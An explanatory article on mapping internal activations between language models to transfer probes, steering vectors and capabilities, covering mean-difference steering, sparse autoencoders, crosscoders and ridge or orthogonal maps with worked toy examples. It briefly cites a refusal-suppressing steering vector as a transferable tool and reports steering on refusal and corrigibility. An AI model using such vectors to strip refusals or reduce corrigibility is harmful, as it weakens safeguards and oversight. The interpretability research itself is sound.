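# Reusing learned capabilities across neural networks by mapping their internal representations

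## What does it mean to map one network's internal representations onto another's?

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of simple arithmetic steps, using constants (its weights) that it acquires in training. The intermediate numbers it computes along the way, called its internal representations, carry information about the input, such as whether a review is favourable or a statement is true. Two networks trained by different teams on similar data often hold much of the same information, but in different arrangements of numbers. Mapping one network's internal representations onto another's means finding a function that takes the first network's intermediate numbers and returns, at least roughly, those the second would compute for the same input. A researcher who has found a useful pattern in the first network can then try it in the second without retraining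 either.

The motive is mostly practical. Some tools work only on the model they were built for. *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* (Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of a classifier that detects when a model is about to answer wrongly and a vector that suppresses refusals. Developers are releasing new open models at a growing rate, and such tools have to be rebuilt for each one. A map between two models needs to be fitted only once and could then transfer any number of tools from one to the other. Sudakov and colleagues fit theirs on 1,030 conversations.

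### One sentence inside a language model

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of text. Given "The capital of France is", it first splits the text into tokens (words or parts of words) and looks up a list of numbers for each. In Gaperon, the model that *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines, each list has 4,096 numbers and passes through 32 layers. In each layer, attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and then a feed-forward step works on each token separately. Gaperon is a transformer, the usual architecture for language models. In a transformer, both operations add their results to the list instead of replacing it, as the equations in *From Directions to Cones* (2025) show. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes it as a shared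 communication channel between the model's components. After the last layer, a matrix converts the final token's list into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The scores are then converted into probabilities, and "Paris" should be among the most probable tokens.

An activation, or hidden state, is the list of numbers a network produces at one layer for one input. Many transfer methods use the activation at the final token because each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so only the final position has access to the whole text.

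One can treat the 4,096 numbers as the coordinates of a point. The space of all such points is the layer's activation space, and the geometry of a flat sheet of paper carries over to it. A direction is a vector in this space along which some property of the processing varies. For example, if activations for favourable reviews lie, on average, further along a vector than activations for unfavourable ones, that vector is a direction for sentiment. A subspace is the set of points that a few directions can reach in combination, just as two non-parallel directions on a table top can reach every point on it.

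Directions have two main uses, probing and steering. A probe is a simple classifier that reads a property off an activation. The one in *Analysing the Residual Stream of Language Models Under Knowledge Conflicts* (2024) multiplies each number in the activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability. To steer a model, a researcher adds a steering vector to its activations while it runs, which changes the model's behaviour but not its weights. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) replaces the activation h with h + a‖h‖w, where w is a direction of length one, ‖h‖ is the length of the activation and a sets the strength of the steering.

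### Why a copied vector means nothing

A tiny network, A, might score reviews using two neurons, each of which computes one number. The first counts favourable words, the second counts unfavourable words, and the next layer subtracts the second count from the first. A review with three favourable words and one unfavourable word gives the activation (3, 1) and a score of 2.

Network B has the same neurons in the opposite order, and its next layer subtracts the first number from the second. The same review gives (1, 3) and again a score of 2. A and B produce the same output for every input, but a steering vector can have opposite effects on them. In A, the vector (1, 0) is equivalent to one extra favourable word. Adding it to A's representation gives (4, 1) and raises the score to 3. Adding it unchanged to B's gives (2, 3) and lowers the score to 1.

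*Interfaces and Modules* (2026) states the rule for a layer of any size. Let the hidden layer be h = σ(W₁x + b₁) and the output y = W₂h + b₂, where σ is a nonlinear function that acts on each number separately. For any matrix P that reorders the neurons, replacing W₁ with PW₁, b₁ with Pb₁ and W₂ with W₂Pᵀ leaves y unchanged.

Reordering is the simplest case. Suppose network C instead rotates A's two numbers by 45 degrees, so that (3, 1) becomes roughly (1.41, 2.83), and its next layer undoes the rotation. The score is still 2, but each coordinate in C mixes the two word counts. The first is proportional to their difference and the second to their sum, so only the first affects the score. The vector (0, 1), which lowers the score in A, therefore does not change the score in C.

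The same manoeuvre works on a full-sized language model. *SliceGPT* (Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues, 2024) proves that the model's outputs stay the same if any chosen rotation is applied to the initial lookup table and every matrix that writes into the residual stream, and the reverse rotation is applied to every matrix that reads from it, even though the activations in the stream change. Rotating the inputs to the nonlinear steps would ordinarily spoil the result, but *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the reverse rotation cancels the rotation before the numbers reach the nonlinearity, and the output matrix restores it afterwards. The proof assumes a normalisation step that only rescales activations. In some models this step also subtracts the mean, so *SliceGPT* first rewrites those models into an equivalent form.

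Ignoring this freedom can corrupt measurements even within one model. Karasan (2026), in *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations*, ran a statistical procedure that counts the significant directions in a set of activations before and after changes of coordinates that preserved the model's function. In one controlled comparison, the count changed for 1,141 of 1,200 texts. Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, point out that such changes do preserve the pairing of a readout with a displacement, meaning how far a given push moves a given score. One extra favourable word adds 1 to the score in A, B and C, as long as the push is written in the coordinates of each.

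Coordinates could be arbitrary, but the evidence is mixed on whether training leaves them that way. The design of the transformer gives no single coordinate of the residual stream a special role, yet some coordinates do stand out in trained models. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) tentatively attributes this to Adam, a common training algorithm that rescales its updates coordinate by coordinate. *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023) compares independently trained networks and reports that, except at the narrowest widths, their neurons correlate less well after the best reordering than those of two random networks. *Soft Matching Distance* (2023) finds that image classifiers trained from different random starts match better neuron by neuron than they do after a rotation, even across architectures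 and datasets. Both findings can be true, since they use different baselines. Even if every neuron had an exact match in the other network, the matches would be in a different order, so a vector copied directly between the networks still wouldn't work.

Real pairs of models also differ in simpler ways. Their activations often have different numbers of dimensions, so a vector from one doesn't fit into the other. The scales can also be very different. Sadeghi and Becker measured how much activations vary among texts of the same class, and found an average variance per dimension of about 0.01 in LLaMA-3.1-8B and between 4,000 and 7,000 in Gemma-3-12B. Adding a vector large enough to overwhelm LLaMA's activations would therefore have little effect on Gemma's.

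### Two measures of a match

Cosine similarity compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths. For vectors u and v it is

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖),

where u · v multiplies the vectors number by number and adds up the products. The value is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposed. A's activation (3, 1) and B's activation (1, 3) have a cosine of 0.6, although the two contain identical information; swap the numbers of one and the cosine is 1. In large spaces, small values can be meaningful. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero, so 0.2 is a weak resemblance but no accident. A component that all activations share will, on the other hand, push every cosine up, which is one reason to subtract the average vector first, as Murphy and Brostow do.

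R-squared measures how well predicted values match actual ones:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors) / (sum of squared deviations of the actual values from their mean).

R-squared is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for guessing the mean every time. It is negative when the predictions are worse than guessing the mean, which happens easily when a map is tested on data it wasn't fitted to. For example, if the actual values are 1, 2 and 3, predictions of 1.5, 2 and 2.5 give an R-squared of 0.75, while predictions of 3, 2 and 1 give −3.

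R-squared and cosine similarity can disagree sharply. If the actual values are 1, 2 and 3 and a map predicts 3, 6 and 9, R-squared is −27 but the cosine is exactly 1, because the predictions have the right direction at three times the scale. A negative R-squared therefore does not by itself show that a map captured nothing. An error of scale may hardly matter for steering, where the researcher sets the strength separately.

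### Capabilities, and four steps for moving them

Researchers most want to transfer capabilities. Balasubramanian, Lin and colleagues (2026) define a capability as a measurable behaviour. The model's average score over a range of questions and prompts must stay well above a baseline, and small changes of wording must not destroy the behaviour. A capability is latent if prompting or intervention can bring it out without further training, and absent if the model can gain it only through training. This distinction matters more for base models, which have had only general training on text, than for post-trained models, which have had further training for desired behaviour.

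Their results include a clear case of a latent capability. The base model Qwen1.5-7B solved 9.2% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, when the prompt asked only for the answer. With the same weights, it solved 64.4% when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. Showing that a model lacks a capability is much harder, because a better prompt might still reveal it.

Most methods for moving a capability, or a tool such as a probe, between networks have four steps, and the toy networks can illustrate each one.

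1. Isolate a pattern in the source model. In A it is (1, 0), the effect of one extra favourable word. Balasubramanian and colleagues run the same questions through two variants of a source model, only one of which reliably shows the capability, and summarise the differences between their activations, for instance by averaging them.
2. Fit a map. The researcher feeds the same inputs to both models and looks for the function that best predicts the target's activations from the source's. If A computes (3, 1) and (0, 2) for two reviews where B computes (1, 3) and (2, 0), the only linear map that fits both is the swap. Between real models the fit is approximate. Sadeghi and Becker fit theirs on neutral text without labels for the concept in question, so a transferred direction can work only as far as both models already encode the concept in ways that the map connects.
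3. Apply the mapped pattern in the target. The swap turns (1, 0) into (0, 1), and adding that to B's activation gives (1, 4).
4. Test the behaviour. B's score rises from 2 to 3, just as A's did. For a language model the test might be accuracy on a set of problems, set against the untouched model and against a random push of comparable strength.

The second step can work only if the two models encode related information. Many of these methods rely on the hypothesis that networks converge on shared representations as they grow.

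The fourth step is still necessary when the fit at the second step is good. In network C, only the first coordinate affects the score. If the second coordinate has ten times the variance of the first, a map into C that reproduces the second perfectly and always guesses the mean for the first has an R-squared of about 0.91, yet it transfers none of the information that determines the score. *Model Alignment Search* (Grant, 2025) argues for judging similarity by its effect on behaviour, since part of any activation may have no influence on the output. It also cautions that successful model stitching, which feeds mapped activations from one network into the later layers of another, does not prove that the two networks perform the task in the same way.

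Mapping one model's activations onto another's leaves both models' weights unchanged, and the target returns to its old behaviour as soon as the intervention stops. Two other methods change the target's weights. One, copying weights, adds the difference between two trained models' weights to those of a third, which typically requires compatible architectures, as Balasubramanian and colleagues note. The other trains the target on another model's outputs.

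## How is a capability isolated as a pattern in a model's activations?

The pattern in network A was easy to isolate because one neuron counted favourable words and did nothing else. Neurons in a language model rarely have such a simple role, and a behaviour such as refusing a request usually involves many of them. Researchers therefore look for directions and subspaces that combine many neurons. Some start with examples of a behaviour and look for what distinguishes the activations those examples produce. Others first break activations into parts, then work out what each part does.

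### Averaging the differences

The simplest recipe needs only two prompts, one with the behaviour and one without. Activation Addition, as *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) describes it, runs both through the model, records the activations at one layer and subtracts one from the other. The result is a steering vector, which the researcher adds at one token position while the model writes. Any two prompts differ in many ways besides the intended one, though, and all of those differences end up in the vector. Contrastive Activation Addition therefore averages over many pairs:

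v = (1/N) Σ (hᵢ⁺ − hᵢ⁻),

where hᵢ⁺ and hᵢ⁻ are the activations at the last token of the positive and negative examples in pair i. A typical pair is the same multiple-choice question followed by two different answer letters, only one of which expresses the behaviour.

Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, prove that this mean minimises the average of ‖h⁺ − h⁻ − v‖², so adding it brings negative activations closer to their positive counterparts, on average, than adding any other single vector. Because the theorem only covers distances between activations, they tested whether the vector changes what the model does by steering Llama-7B-Chat on seven behaviours, choosing the strength on separate validation questions. The mean difference had the highest accuracy on all seven. On refusal it reached 90%, against 80% for the weights of a trained classifier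 and 64% for a method based on principal components. On wealth-seeking the scores were closer, at 62%, 54% and 56% respectively. The mean difference also did best when they subtracted the vectors, which should suppress a behaviour if adding them causes it.

Averaging cancels accidental differences between examples but not systematic ones. If every polite example is longer than its rude counterpart, the mean difference reflects length as well as politeness. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) addresses this by finding directions along which the target class varies a lot and other classes vary little, then keeping only the part of the mean difference that lies in them. The contrast can also be between two variants of one model, which is how UNLOCK, a method for transferring capabilities, finds its reasoning directions.

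### Principal components

Principal component analysis (PCA) subtracts the mean from a set of vectors and finds the direction along which they vary most. It then finds the direction of greatest remaining variance at right angles to the first, and so on. Researchers usually compute these directions with singular value decomposition (SVD), which factors a matrix X, with one vector per row, as X = UΣVᵀ. The columns of V are perpendicular directions in activation space, and the diagonal entries of Σ measure how far the data extend along each. When the rows have a mean of zero, the columns of V are the principal components. Like averaging, PCA needs contrast pairs, but the researcher can keep as many components as seem useful, so the result can be a single direction or a subspace.

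The mean difference and the first principal component can point in different directions for the same data. Suppose three pairs of prompts give the differences (3, 1), (1, 1) and (2, 1). Their mean is (2, 1). Subtracting it leaves (1, 0), (−1, 0) and (0, 0), which vary only in the first coordinate, so the first principal component is (1, 0). The behaviour's most consistent effect is to raise the second coordinate by 1, but PCA discards this because it is the same in every pair. If later layers depend only on the second coordinate, steering along (1, 0) has no effect.

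Centring causes most of the disagreement. Without it, the first singular vector of the same three differences is roughly (0.92, 0.40), within three degrees of the mean's direction. *EasySteer* (2025), a software framework for steering, offers two variants of PCA that differ in this way. One uses the differences directly. The other subtracts each pair's midpoint from both of its members, which turns a difference d into d/2 and −d/2. These always average to zero, so centring removes nothing, and the result for the three pairs is again (0.92, 0.40). A component also has no natural sign, since v and −v describe the same line. *EasySteer* projects the positive and negative examples onto v and reverses v if the negative examples have the higher average projection.

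Im and Li found the same problem in real activations. For corrigibility, a model's willingness to accept correction, the positive and negative examples differed along a direction nearly perpendicular to the one PCA returned. To test whether a component has a causal effect, researchers add it, subtract it, and compare the effect with that of a random vector of equal length, as they do for a mean difference.

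### Sparse autoencoders

Contrast can only find what the researcher thought to contrast. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labelled examples. It is a separate network, trained to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Leask, Nanda and Al Moubayed (2025), in *Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)*, give its equations as

f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc),

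x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec,

where x is the activation, x̂ is its reconstruction, and f holds one number for each entry in the dictionary. The function σ keeps these numbers from going negative and makes most of them zero. Each entry, or latent, contributes one column of W_dec, multiplied by its number in f. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λS(f),

where S is a penalty on descriptions that use many latents and λ sets its weight.

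For example, suppose a dictionary contains the entries (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The activation (3, 4) can be written exactly as 3 times the first entry plus 4 times the second, or as 5 times the third. If S adds up the numbers in f, the penalty is 7λ for the first description and 5λ for the second, so training favours the second. A larger λ gives descriptions that use fewer entries but reconstruct the activation less accurately. TopK SAEs limit the number of entries directly by keeping only the k largest numbers in f.

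Training an SAE requires no labels, but Leask and colleagues say it takes activations for hundreds of millions or even billions of tokens. The result is a dictionary of thousands of unnamed directions. Researchers usually infer a latent's meaning from the texts on which it is most active, but a convincing description is weak evidence that the model has learned the feature described. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) note in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* that SAEs can yield plausible descriptions even for transformers with random weights.

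A latent that is active whenever a model does arithmetic may play no part in producing the answer. To test whether it does, a researcher subtracts the latent's contribution from the activation, or adds more of it, and measures the change in the output. Replacing x with the full reconstruction x̂ is a coarser test, which shows how well the dictionary as a whole captures the information the model uses.

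Deleting parts one at a time, or all together, can still mislead. Two parts may cancel each other out, so deleting both changes nothing but deleting only one does. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026) apply a stricter standard to a method that splits up the model's weights instead of its activations. For any input, the parts the method classes as unnecessary must be removable in any combination, including combinations chosen to do the most damage. So far they have applied the method to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

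### Dictionaries for more than one model

An SAE learns a dictionary for one layer of one model, while a crosscoder learns a single dictionary for several layers or several models. The crosscoder's input is the activations that each layer or model produces for the same text. Every latent has a separate direction in each activation space, so a crosscoder for two models matches directions in one with directions in the other. Crosscoders are the standard tool for comparing a model with its fine-tuned version, where a latent that contributes to only one of the two may represent something that fine-tuning added or removed.

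The data must be matched activations, which are harder to collect when the models split text into tokens differently. In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) extended each model's window of tokens until all the windows decoded to the same text, then took the activation at the last token of each. They trained several kinds of shared dictionary on four base models from different families, each with about a billion parameters. The crosscoder's reconstructions explained 57% of the variance on average and only 23% for Gemma-3, while separate SAEs explained 83%. Crosscoders also need activations from all the participating models to choose the active latents.

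Ognev and colleagues' SharedSAE gives each model its own encoder and decoder around the common dictionary. In half of the training steps, one randomly chosen model determines which latents are active for all four. In the other half, all four models jointly determine the selection, after a rescaling that keeps the model with the largest activations from dominating. The resulting dictionary works with one model at a time and explains 80% of the variance. To test whether a shared latent has a causal effect, a researcher intervenes in each model separately, using that model's own direction for the latent.

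ITDA, which Leask and colleagues designed with comparison between models in mind, fills its dictionary with actual activations instead of learned directions. For each new activation, the procedure is as follows:

1. Find the dictionary entry whose dot product with the activation is largest in magnitude.
2. Subtract the activation's projection onto that entry.
3. Repeat both steps on the remainder, up to a fixed number of entries.
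4. If the squared error of the reconstruction still exceeds a threshold, add the activation itself to the dictionary, scaled to length one.

Each dictionary entry is labeled with the text and token that produced it. A vector from one model is meaningless in another, but both models can process the same text, so running that text through the second model gives the entry's counterpart without a fitted map. Leask and colleagues measured the similarity of two models as the fraction of all labels in either dictionary that appear in both. Among five copies of GPT-2 small trained from different random starts, this measure matched layers to their counterparts with 88% accuracy, compared with 69% for linear CKA, a standard similarity index, and 87% for an older method that compares activations with those for a fixed set of texts. The overlap was 0.56 to 0.59 for two copies of the same architecture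 and 0.46 to 0.47 between GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium.

ITDA needs only about a million tokens, so Leask and colleagues were able to build dictionaries for Llama 3.1 models with 70 and 405 billion parameters. But ITDA is less accurate than some SAEs. On the small Pythia models it generally did better than the original type of SAE but worse than TopK SAEs, and on Gemma 2 2B it did substantially worse than the available SAEs. The labels can also be misleading. One entry came from the word "a" but responded most strongly to passages about helping students with homework. Entries that share a label don't necessarily share a function, so they need to be tested with interventions, just as an SAE's latents do.

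### Subspaces that carry a variable

Distributed alignment search begins with a hypothesis about what the model computes. Huang and Hahn (2026), in *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, describe it as a supervised search for the subspace that holds a chosen variable. The data are pairs of inputs on which the variable takes different values, with the output that should follow if that variable alone changed. For an input with activation h and another with activation h′, the intervention is

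h_new = h + P(h′ − h),

where P projects onto the candidate subspace. It replaces the part of h inside the subspace with the corresponding part of h′ and leaves the rest alone. Training adjusts a rotation of the activation space until the subspace formed by a few of the rotated coordinates produces the predicted outputs.

In network A, the variable might be the balance of favourable over unfavourable words. One review gives the activation (3, 1) and a score of 2, and another gives (0, 2) and a score of −2. The right subspace is the line through (1, −1). Replacing the first activation's component along that line with the second's gives (1, 3), which scores −2, as the hypothesis predicts. The same replacement along the perpendicular line through (1, 1) gives (2, 0) and leaves the score at 2. A search through individual neurons would miss the right subspace because it is diagonal to both neurons'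 axes.

The method's main advantage over dictionaries is that the causal test is part of the training. The subspace it finds must still pass that test on input pairs not used in training, because a flexible search may find a subspace that produces the right outputs but isn't the one the model normally uses. The method also finds only variables that someone thought of in advance.

Huang and Hahn's unsupervised method, neighbour distance minimisation, rotates the activation space and divides the rotated coordinates into blocks. It relies on some features being mutually exclusive. For example, the previous word can't be both "the" and "under", so features for different previous words can share a subspace without interfering. If a block contains exactly one such group of features, the activations projected onto it cluster along a few lines, and each has a close neighbour. The projections spread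 out if the block mixes parts of several groups. Training therefore adjusts the rotation to minimise the distance from each projected activation to its nearest neighbour, summed over all blocks. When two blocks still carry too much information about each other, the procedure merges them.

Unlike the search, the causal tests need labels. In GPT-2 Small, earlier work had established where certain variables should appear, such as the previous token or the name of a sentence's subject. Huang and Hahn swapped one block at a time between inputs and scored how concentrated the effect was in a few blocks, from 0 to 1. They consider scores above 0.6 satisfactory. Their partition averaged 0.71, with individual scores from 0.38 to 0.90. Subspaces built by clustering SAE features averaged 0.56, and a random rotation averaged 0.21.

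They also tried Qwen2.5-1.5B on prompts that first claim Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in Literature and later ask for the field. The model can copy "Literature" from the prompt or recall "Physics" from training, and it copied about 60% of the time over many such prompts. They then replaced one 256-dimensional block of its activations with the values from a run that used a made-up name instead of Planck's, so that the model had nothing to recall. With this change, the model copied from the prompt every time. Replacing the same block had no such effect when the values came from a run that disrupted copying instead, while a 64-dimensional block affected only copying. Some of the smaller blocks had no clear interpretation, and the method assumes that meaningful subspaces are perpendicular.

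### Are concepts directions?

Steering with a fixed vector and summing dictionary entries both presuppose that concepts correspond to directions. The general claim is the linear representation hypothesis. In the version of Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, every representation has the form

f(x) = z₁(x)a₁ + z₂(x)a₂ + … + z_M(x)a_M,

where the aᵢ are fixed directions and zᵢ(x) measures how strongly feature i is present in the input x. There may be far more features than dimensions, so the directions can't all be perpendicular. The features remain recoverable because only a small number of them, at most K, are present in any one input. Peng and colleagues prove that if such a dictionary exists and the inputs are varied enough, any smaller dictionary that is equally exact must use at least 2K features for some input. They concede that one could read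 so strong a conclusion as a reason to doubt the hypothesis, since SAEs trained on the same activations often disagree.

More direct evidence against it comes from features that occupy more than one dimension. Huang and Hahn cite work that found such features for days of the week, months and years. Suppose the seven days lie evenly spaced around a circle, in order. The vector from Monday to Tuesday then means "one day later" only when it starts from Monday. Adding it to Friday gives a point closest to Thursday. The days still lie in a plane, which a map between models could carry across, but no single steering vector moves every day forward by one. Huang and Hahn also cite a finding that recurrent networks, an older type that reads a sequence one step at a time, can store sequences in a non-linear form.

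Linearity is therefore an assumption best tested for each concept. It works well enough for refusal in Im and Li's experiments. But when a transferred vector fails, the concept may never have been a single direction in the source model, in which case a better map would not help.

### Do the same features recur?

A dictionary is much more useful for transfer if another model would yield the same entries. But "the same" has several meanings, as Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, show for SAEs of a single model. Two latents may have similar directions, be active on the same inputs, or have similar effects on the output. They prove that the first two are independent: latents with identical directions may never be active together, and latents at right angles may always be. If the output depends linearly on the activation, through a matrix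 J, then

causal similarity = activation similarity × cos(Jdⱼ, Jdₖ),

where dⱼ and dₖ are the two directions. Between models, comparing directions is impossible until someone has fitted a map, so most cross-model studies compare activity instead.

Even when SAEs are trained on the same model, only some features reappear from one run to the next. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs with 131,000 latents on a layer of Llama 3 8B, varying only the random initialization, and found that only 30% of the features were shared. Gerasimov and colleagues used 96 SAEs with 16,384 latents each on GPT-2 and found that a feature had, on average, a 75% chance of reappearing in another run, counting a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 as a match. The two figures don't contradict each other, because the models and dictionary sizes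 differ.

The features that don't recur seem to matter less. Gerasimov and colleagues deleted features from the reconstructions and found that removing stable ones harmed next-token prediction much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The unstable features were rarer and more often tied to spelling or punctuation. They also tended to fall in the same subspace from run to run, which suggests that different SAEs divide that subspace differently. Researchers might therefore be able to transfer the subspace even where no individual feature is reproducible.

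Peng and colleagues propose that some of the variation arises because an SAE recovers the most common features in its training data first, and larger dictionaries add rarer ones. They tested this on two embedding models, which turn texts into vectors for tasks such as search. About 70% of the features in SAEs with roughly 4,000 latents had matches in every larger SAE, up to 131,072 latents. Between SAEs trained on different kinds of text, 26% to 59% of features matched, compared with usually 0% and at most 15% of principal components. Each comparison was within a single embedding model.

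*Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (Bello, Das and colleagues, 2025) reports that the SAE dictionaries of two separate models, Gemma-2B and Gemma-9B, are approximately linear transformations of each other, based on a lower fitting error than for random matrices. The comparison assumes that both dictionaries list corresponding features in the same order, which separate training does not ensure. *One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) instead maps the activations of four models into a common space and trains a single SAE there. For the same input, any two models shared about 24 of their 32 active features, a Jaccard overlap of about 0.6. A model left out of the SAE's training did equally well. However, the mapping had already aligned the models' activations before the SAE was applied, so the overlap doesn't show that independent training produces the same features.

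The same reservation applies to SharedSAE, whose training rewards agreement, but Ognev and colleagues also tested properties that the training did not reward. They scored how well a written description of each latent predicted its activity in each model, and these scores correlated at above 0.9 between models. Scores for how strongly each latent influences the output agreed less, with an average correlation of only 0.48 between models. Steering with the same latent often moved all four models towards the same concept, but latents that detected particular tokens never steered any of them.

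## How is a map between two models' activation spaces fitted?

Fitting a map between two activation spaces is a regression problem: the aim is a function f that predicts the target model B's activations from those of the source model A on the same texts. Researchers nearly always measure the error by squared distance, so they minimise

Σ ‖h_B(x) − f(h_A(x))‖²,

where the sum runs over the texts x, and h_A(x) and h_B(x) are the two activations. They still have to choose the texts, a family of functions and the layers to connect.

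*Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (2026) traces the idea of mapping between activation spaces to a 2013 finding about word embeddings, the vectors that represent single words. Their geometry is similar enough across languages for a simple linear map to align them.

### Pairing the activations

Recording only the final token's activation, as Sudakov and colleagues do, makes pairing easy but yields just one pair per text. Researchers can get far more pairs by recording the activation at every token, as long as the two models' tokens correspond. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, used models that share a tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens. They fitted their maps on 180,000 web texts, taking up to 512 tokens from each.

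Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Ventriloquist LLMs*, allow different tokenizers by pairing each target token with the first source token that ends at the same character or later. If the target splits "unhappiness" into "un" and "happiness", and the source splits it into "unhapp" and "iness", the rule pairs "un" with "unhapp" and "happiness" with "iness". The activation for "unhapp" reflects four characters that the target has yet to process at "un", so the two activations in that pair don't hold quite the same information.

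A map is only dependable for activations like those in its fitting data. Sadeghi and Becker fitted their maps on 12,800 texts made from Wikipedia sentences. The maps had an R-squared of 0.48 to 0.70 on new sentences of the same kind, but only 0.13 to 0.47 on the texts they used to test truthfulness and sentiment. Chen and colleagues suspect a similar mismatch behind one of their weaker results, the transfer of vectors for following instructions. They computed these vectors at the end of a chat prompt, near special formatting markers that don't occur in ordinary web text. Balasubramanian and colleagues avoid the mismatch by fitting UNLOCK's map on the same questions they use to derive the capability direction, though such a map may be unreliable on other inputs.

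When one map covers many layers, the layers with large activations would dominate the squared error. Sudakov and colleagues therefore subtract each layer's mean and divide by its standard deviation before fitting, and reverse the scaling afterwards.

### Least squares and the ridge penalty

The most common choice is an affine map,

f(h_A) = M h_A + b,

where M is a matrix and b a fixed offset. M has a row for every dimension of B's space and a column for every dimension of A's, so the two models can have different widths.

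Suppose A's activations for three texts are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and B's are (0, 2), (1, 0) and (1, 2). B's first coordinate always equals A's second, and B's second is always twice A's first. Least squares therefore finds b = 0 and

M = [[0, 1], [2, 0]],

where each inner bracket is a row of the matrix. The error is exactly zero.

This perfect fit doesn't show that the map is right. An affine map in two dimensions has six adjustable numbers, and three texts supply six equations, so least squares would have fitted any three target activations perfectly. Testing the map requires a fourth text. In 4,096 dimensions, an affine map can usually fit up to 4,097 texts perfectly. If each of Sudakov and colleagues' 1,030 conversations contributes one activation per layer, infinitely many maps fit them all, and most would fail on new text.

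Ridge regression is the usual remedy. It minimises

Σ ‖h_B − M h_A − b‖² + α‖M‖²,

where ‖M‖² is the sum of the squared entries of M, and α sets the weight of the penalty. If the rows of X and Y hold the two models' activations with their means subtracted, the solution is

Mᵀ = (XᵀX + αI)⁻¹XᵀY,

where I is the identity matrix. Setting α to zero gives ordinary least squares, provided the inverse exists. Sadeghi and Becker chose α by testing the map on 3,200 further texts.

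The penalty shrinks the map most along directions in which A's activations extend least. In the example, with α = 1 and without an offset or centring, M becomes [[0.125, 0.625], [1.25, 0.25]]. A's activations extend furthest along (1, 1), and the new map sends this vector to 75% of its correct image. They extend least along (1, −1), which the map sends to only 50% of its correct image. Shrinkage limits the damage from noise, because activations that hardly vary along a direction give little evidence about where the map should send it. But a concept that rarely comes up in the fitting texts may lie along such a direction. Chen and colleagues suspect that squared error favours common features even without a penalty, because these features account for more of the variance and fitting them reduces the error most.

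### Steering vectors and probes move by different rules

A steering vector v is a displacement, so the researcher needs to know how far B's activation moves when A's moves by v. The offset cancels:

(M(h + v) + b) − (Mh + b) = Mv.

In the example, the steering vector (1, −1) becomes M(1, −1) = (−1, 2).

A probe w turns an activation into a score, w · h. The moved probe should give B's activations the same scores that w gives A's, so the map has to be undone first:

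w′ = (M⁻¹)ᵀw.

For w = (1, 1), the scores on A's three activations are 1, 1 and 2. The rule gives w′ = (1, 0.5), which produces the same scores on B's three activations. Mapping w as if it were a steering vector gives (1, 2), which produces scores of 4, 1 and 5. The rules differ because M doubles one coordinate. A steering vector's component along that coordinate must double to have the same effect, while a weight on it must halve to give the same score. If the map has an offset, the scores from w′ differ from the originals by a constant, which shifts the threshold but not the ranking.

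M has no inverse when the models have different widths, so researchers fit a second map from B to A, with matrix N, and use w′ = Nᵀw. This maps B's activation into A's space and applies the original probe there. Sadeghi and Becker fit the two maps separately to compare how well probes and steering vectors transfer. Chen and colleagues train them together and penalise maps that don't undo each other by adding the squared errors from both round trips (A to B to A, and B to A to B) to the two reconstruction errors.

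One experiment measured how much a round trip loses by mapping a model's activations into another model's space and back, then letting the first model finish its computation. It covered three pairs of models, each pair from a single family. The smaller model's error in predicting the next token rose by less than 1% in every pair. The larger model's error rose by 1.4% to 13%, as expected when activations pass through a space with fewer dimensions.

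Using the wrong rule can ruin a transfer. Sadeghi and Becker moved probes for truthfulness and sentiment between LLaMA, Qwen and Gemma models, and measured how much of the target's own above-chance performance each probe kept. Probes moved into Gemma kept 86% to 91% under the correct rule, but at most 17% under the steering rule, which left one worse than chance. The same mistake did much less damage in LLaMA and Qwen, where probes still kept 62% to 87%, so a researcher working only with those models might not have noticed it. The opposite mistake, moving a mean-difference steering vector by the probe rule, weakened the vector's effect in all twelve transfers.

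### Rotations and reflections

An orthogonal map can rotate and reflect the activation space but not stretch it. Finding the best one is the orthogonal Procrustes problem, which has an exact solution. After subtracting each model's mean activation, the researcher computes the cross-covariance and its singular value decomposition,

Σ h_B h_Aᵀ = USVᵀ,

and takes Q = UVᵀ. Because QᵀQ = I, the map preserves every length and angle. The inverse of Q is its transpose, so (Q⁻¹)ᵀ = Q, and the rules for probes and steering vectors become the same.

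Restricting the map to be orthogonal makes it harder to overfit, since the map cannot stretch a direction to match noise, but the fit is poor when the models use different scales. In the example, Q is roughly [[0.16, 0.99], [0.99, −0.16]], which is close to a swap because no orthogonal map can double a coordinate. It sends (1, −1) to about (−0.82, 1.15), nine degrees away from the correct direction. The same method still preserves all lengths and angles if B's space is wider than A's, but the map has to discard some directions if B's space is narrower.

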